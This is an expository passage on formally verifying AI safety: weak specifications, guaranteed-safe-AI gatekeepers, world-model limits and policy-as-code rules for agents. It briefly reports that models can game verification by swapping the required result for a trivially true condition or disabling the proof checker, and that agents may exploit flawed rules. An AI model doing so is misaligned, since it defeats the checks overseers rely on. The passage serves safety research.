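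VeriContest also tests specifications directly, by running them as programs to see whether they accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Of 1,316 samples from Vempaty and colleagues' system that were verified and passed the ordinary tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed the full set of checks.

Other studies also found problems with specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successful programs by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds formal specifications and proofs to 500 realistic software-repair tasks, and identifies writing the specification as the main unsolved challenge.

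The argument about capability no longer applies when the agent writes the specification itself, because a better prover can then succeed by choosing a statement that is easy to prove. Bursuc and colleagues therefore do not let models change the specification, since a model could, for example, replace the required result with a condition that is always true. They also reject answers that switch off the proof checker.

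Proof-carrying code avoids the problem because the receiver writes the policy once, before seeing any program. But the policy can be narrow. A packet filter that satisfies the kernel's memory rules may still discard the packets its user wanted. So the method works best when a short, fixed policy covers the harm, and it is much less clear how to write such a policy for harm in general.

### Guaranteed safe AI

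Some researchers want to extend this approach from memory safety to the effects of AI on the world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that powerful AI systems should be built to provably meet requirements that humans specify. They expect AI to make this feasible by finding the proofs. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because simple software can check its proofs.

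Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components that such a guarantee needs:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

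A gatekeeper can then allow an action only if it comes with a valid certificate, and use a safe fallback otherwise. The water tank shield is a very small version of this design. Its world model is the amount of water people can draw, and its specification is the permitted water levels.

The guarantee may be a probability. Suppose a certificate shows that, according to the world model, an action leads to a forbidden outcome with probability at most ε. Let δ be the probability that the real world behaves in a way that the model excludes. Then:

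```
probability of a forbidden outcome ≤ ε + δ
```

A more capable AI can find certificates with a smaller ε. But a proof checker can't measure δ, which depends on evidence about the world. If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, the certificate leaves a risk of up to about 1%. There is a further risk that the specification fails to forbid something harmful.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme set out to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, and to have AI produce solutions with certificates for practical problems such as managing electricity grids. A grid suits this approach well because engineers have equations for how power flows and can state safety as limits on quantities such as voltage and frequency. The world model doesn't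 have to predict how much electricity each household will use, as long as total demand stays within an assumed range.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues in detail against this approach. He points out that a proof is about symbols, so it can establish facts about a model of the world but not about the world itself. The difference rarely matters for a small program on reliable hardware. But the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or mass manipulation, depend on human bodies and minds. Nobody has models of these that are close to accurate enough, or the measurements of their current state needed for prediction.

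He also doubts that AI will remove this obstacle in time, because building an accurate model of the human body takes experiments, whereas finding proofs takes only computation. An AI capable enough to build such a model might already be dangerous.

The specification is a separate difficulty. Even with a perfect simulation of how a person would react to a message, we would still need a formula to separate honest persuasion from manipulation. *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, lists modelling the environment and writing formal specifications among the main challenges for verifying AI. Seshia later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, so the approach's proponents know about these problems.

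Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to a world model, but they argue that the model doesn't have to be complete. It can include uncertainty, and it can leave out details as long as it covers everything that might happen. People can inspect the model and argue about its assumptions, which is harder to do with the reasons for trusting an AI that has passed some tests. An operator can also restrict the AI to tasks for which good models exist.

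These replies seem right for electricity grids and much of engineering. They are weaker for people, because a model that covers everything people might do may leave the AI with nothing it can safely do. When people could draw up to 4 litres a minute from the tank, no shield existed. Similarly, if a world model allows a person to react to an email in any way, including by hurting someone, no email can get a certificate. Some emails could get one under a narrower model, but the guarantee would depend on a claim about human behaviour that no proof supports.

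Designers can sometimes restrict an action instead of modelling its consequences. For example, a machine that makes DNA could reject every sequence that isn't on an approved list. Checking the list is easy and requires no model of the human body. But biologists still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the machine will reject a harmless new vaccine until they add its sequence. This is the usual drawback of a conservative check, and in this case a better prover wouldn't reduce it.

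### Policies that models write

Someone has to write the formal rules, and organisations mostly write theirs in ordinary language. Some are easy to translate into formal rules. In one of Meijer's examples, a car dealer's chatbot must not sell a car below a fixed price, so a program can check any proposed sale by comparing two numbers. But a hospital or bank may have hundreds of rules, many of them vague.

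In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a language model translates the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy into rules in Cedar, a language for stating which requests to allow. A program then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. If either check finds a problem, the first model tries again. Ordinary software enforces the finished rules, so a prompt injection can't make it ignore one.

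They tested this on a simulated medical-records system with a policy of 88 rules. Hong and colleagues had written that policy for an earlier study, with help from a language model, and had turned 23 of its rules into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover substantially more of the policy. Their main evidence is the share of recorded runs that the rules would have blocked:

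| Ordinary tasks | Runs that tried to change a record | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 89 | 100% |
| Tools with fixed forms | 84 | 94.0% |
| The same, with the handwritten rules | 86 | 98.8% |

This is weak evidence of coverage, because a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked 100% of these runs. The main text doesn't state how many of the 88 rules the translation captures. Comments in the published Cedar files list rules from about 16 numbered clauses of the policy, and four of its eight sections have no Cedar rules. A clause may contain several rules, so these counts don't give the exact share of rules captured. Some Cedar rules came from Hong and colleagues' software rather than the written policy.

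The blocks may still have been correct. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing a record. An agent that could respond to the block might have asked for confirmation and then finished the task. But Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, as in the tests of Tether, so we can't tell how much useful work these rules would prevent. They warn that developers may switch the rules off if they are too restrictive.

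The published rules show how meaning can change in translation. The policy requires the agent to keep its queries narrow, and the Cedar version forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time. But some tasks may need more than 50 records, and others so few that a request for 50 would be far too broad. Another rule is meant to stop the agent from requesting clinical data without naming a patient. It matches requests with an empty patient field, so it wouldn't match a request that left the field out altogether, unless other software filled it in first.

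The program that checks the rules can't detect either problem, because both rules are well formed and have an effect. Only the second language model compares them with the policy's original meaning, and it can make mistakes. The guarantee therefore covers the enforcement of the Cedar rules, but not whether they match the policy.

Using such a judge here is still better than using it on every tool call. The rules are fixed before the agent starts work, so people have time to review them, and an attacker's web page can't influence the translation. Cedar is also fairly easy to read. Reviewers could test the rules against examples of permitted and forbidden requests, much as VeriContest tests specifications. This would probably have exposed the missing patient field if someone had included that case. However, a mistake that reviewers miss applies to every later request, and a capable agent has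 many chances to find it.
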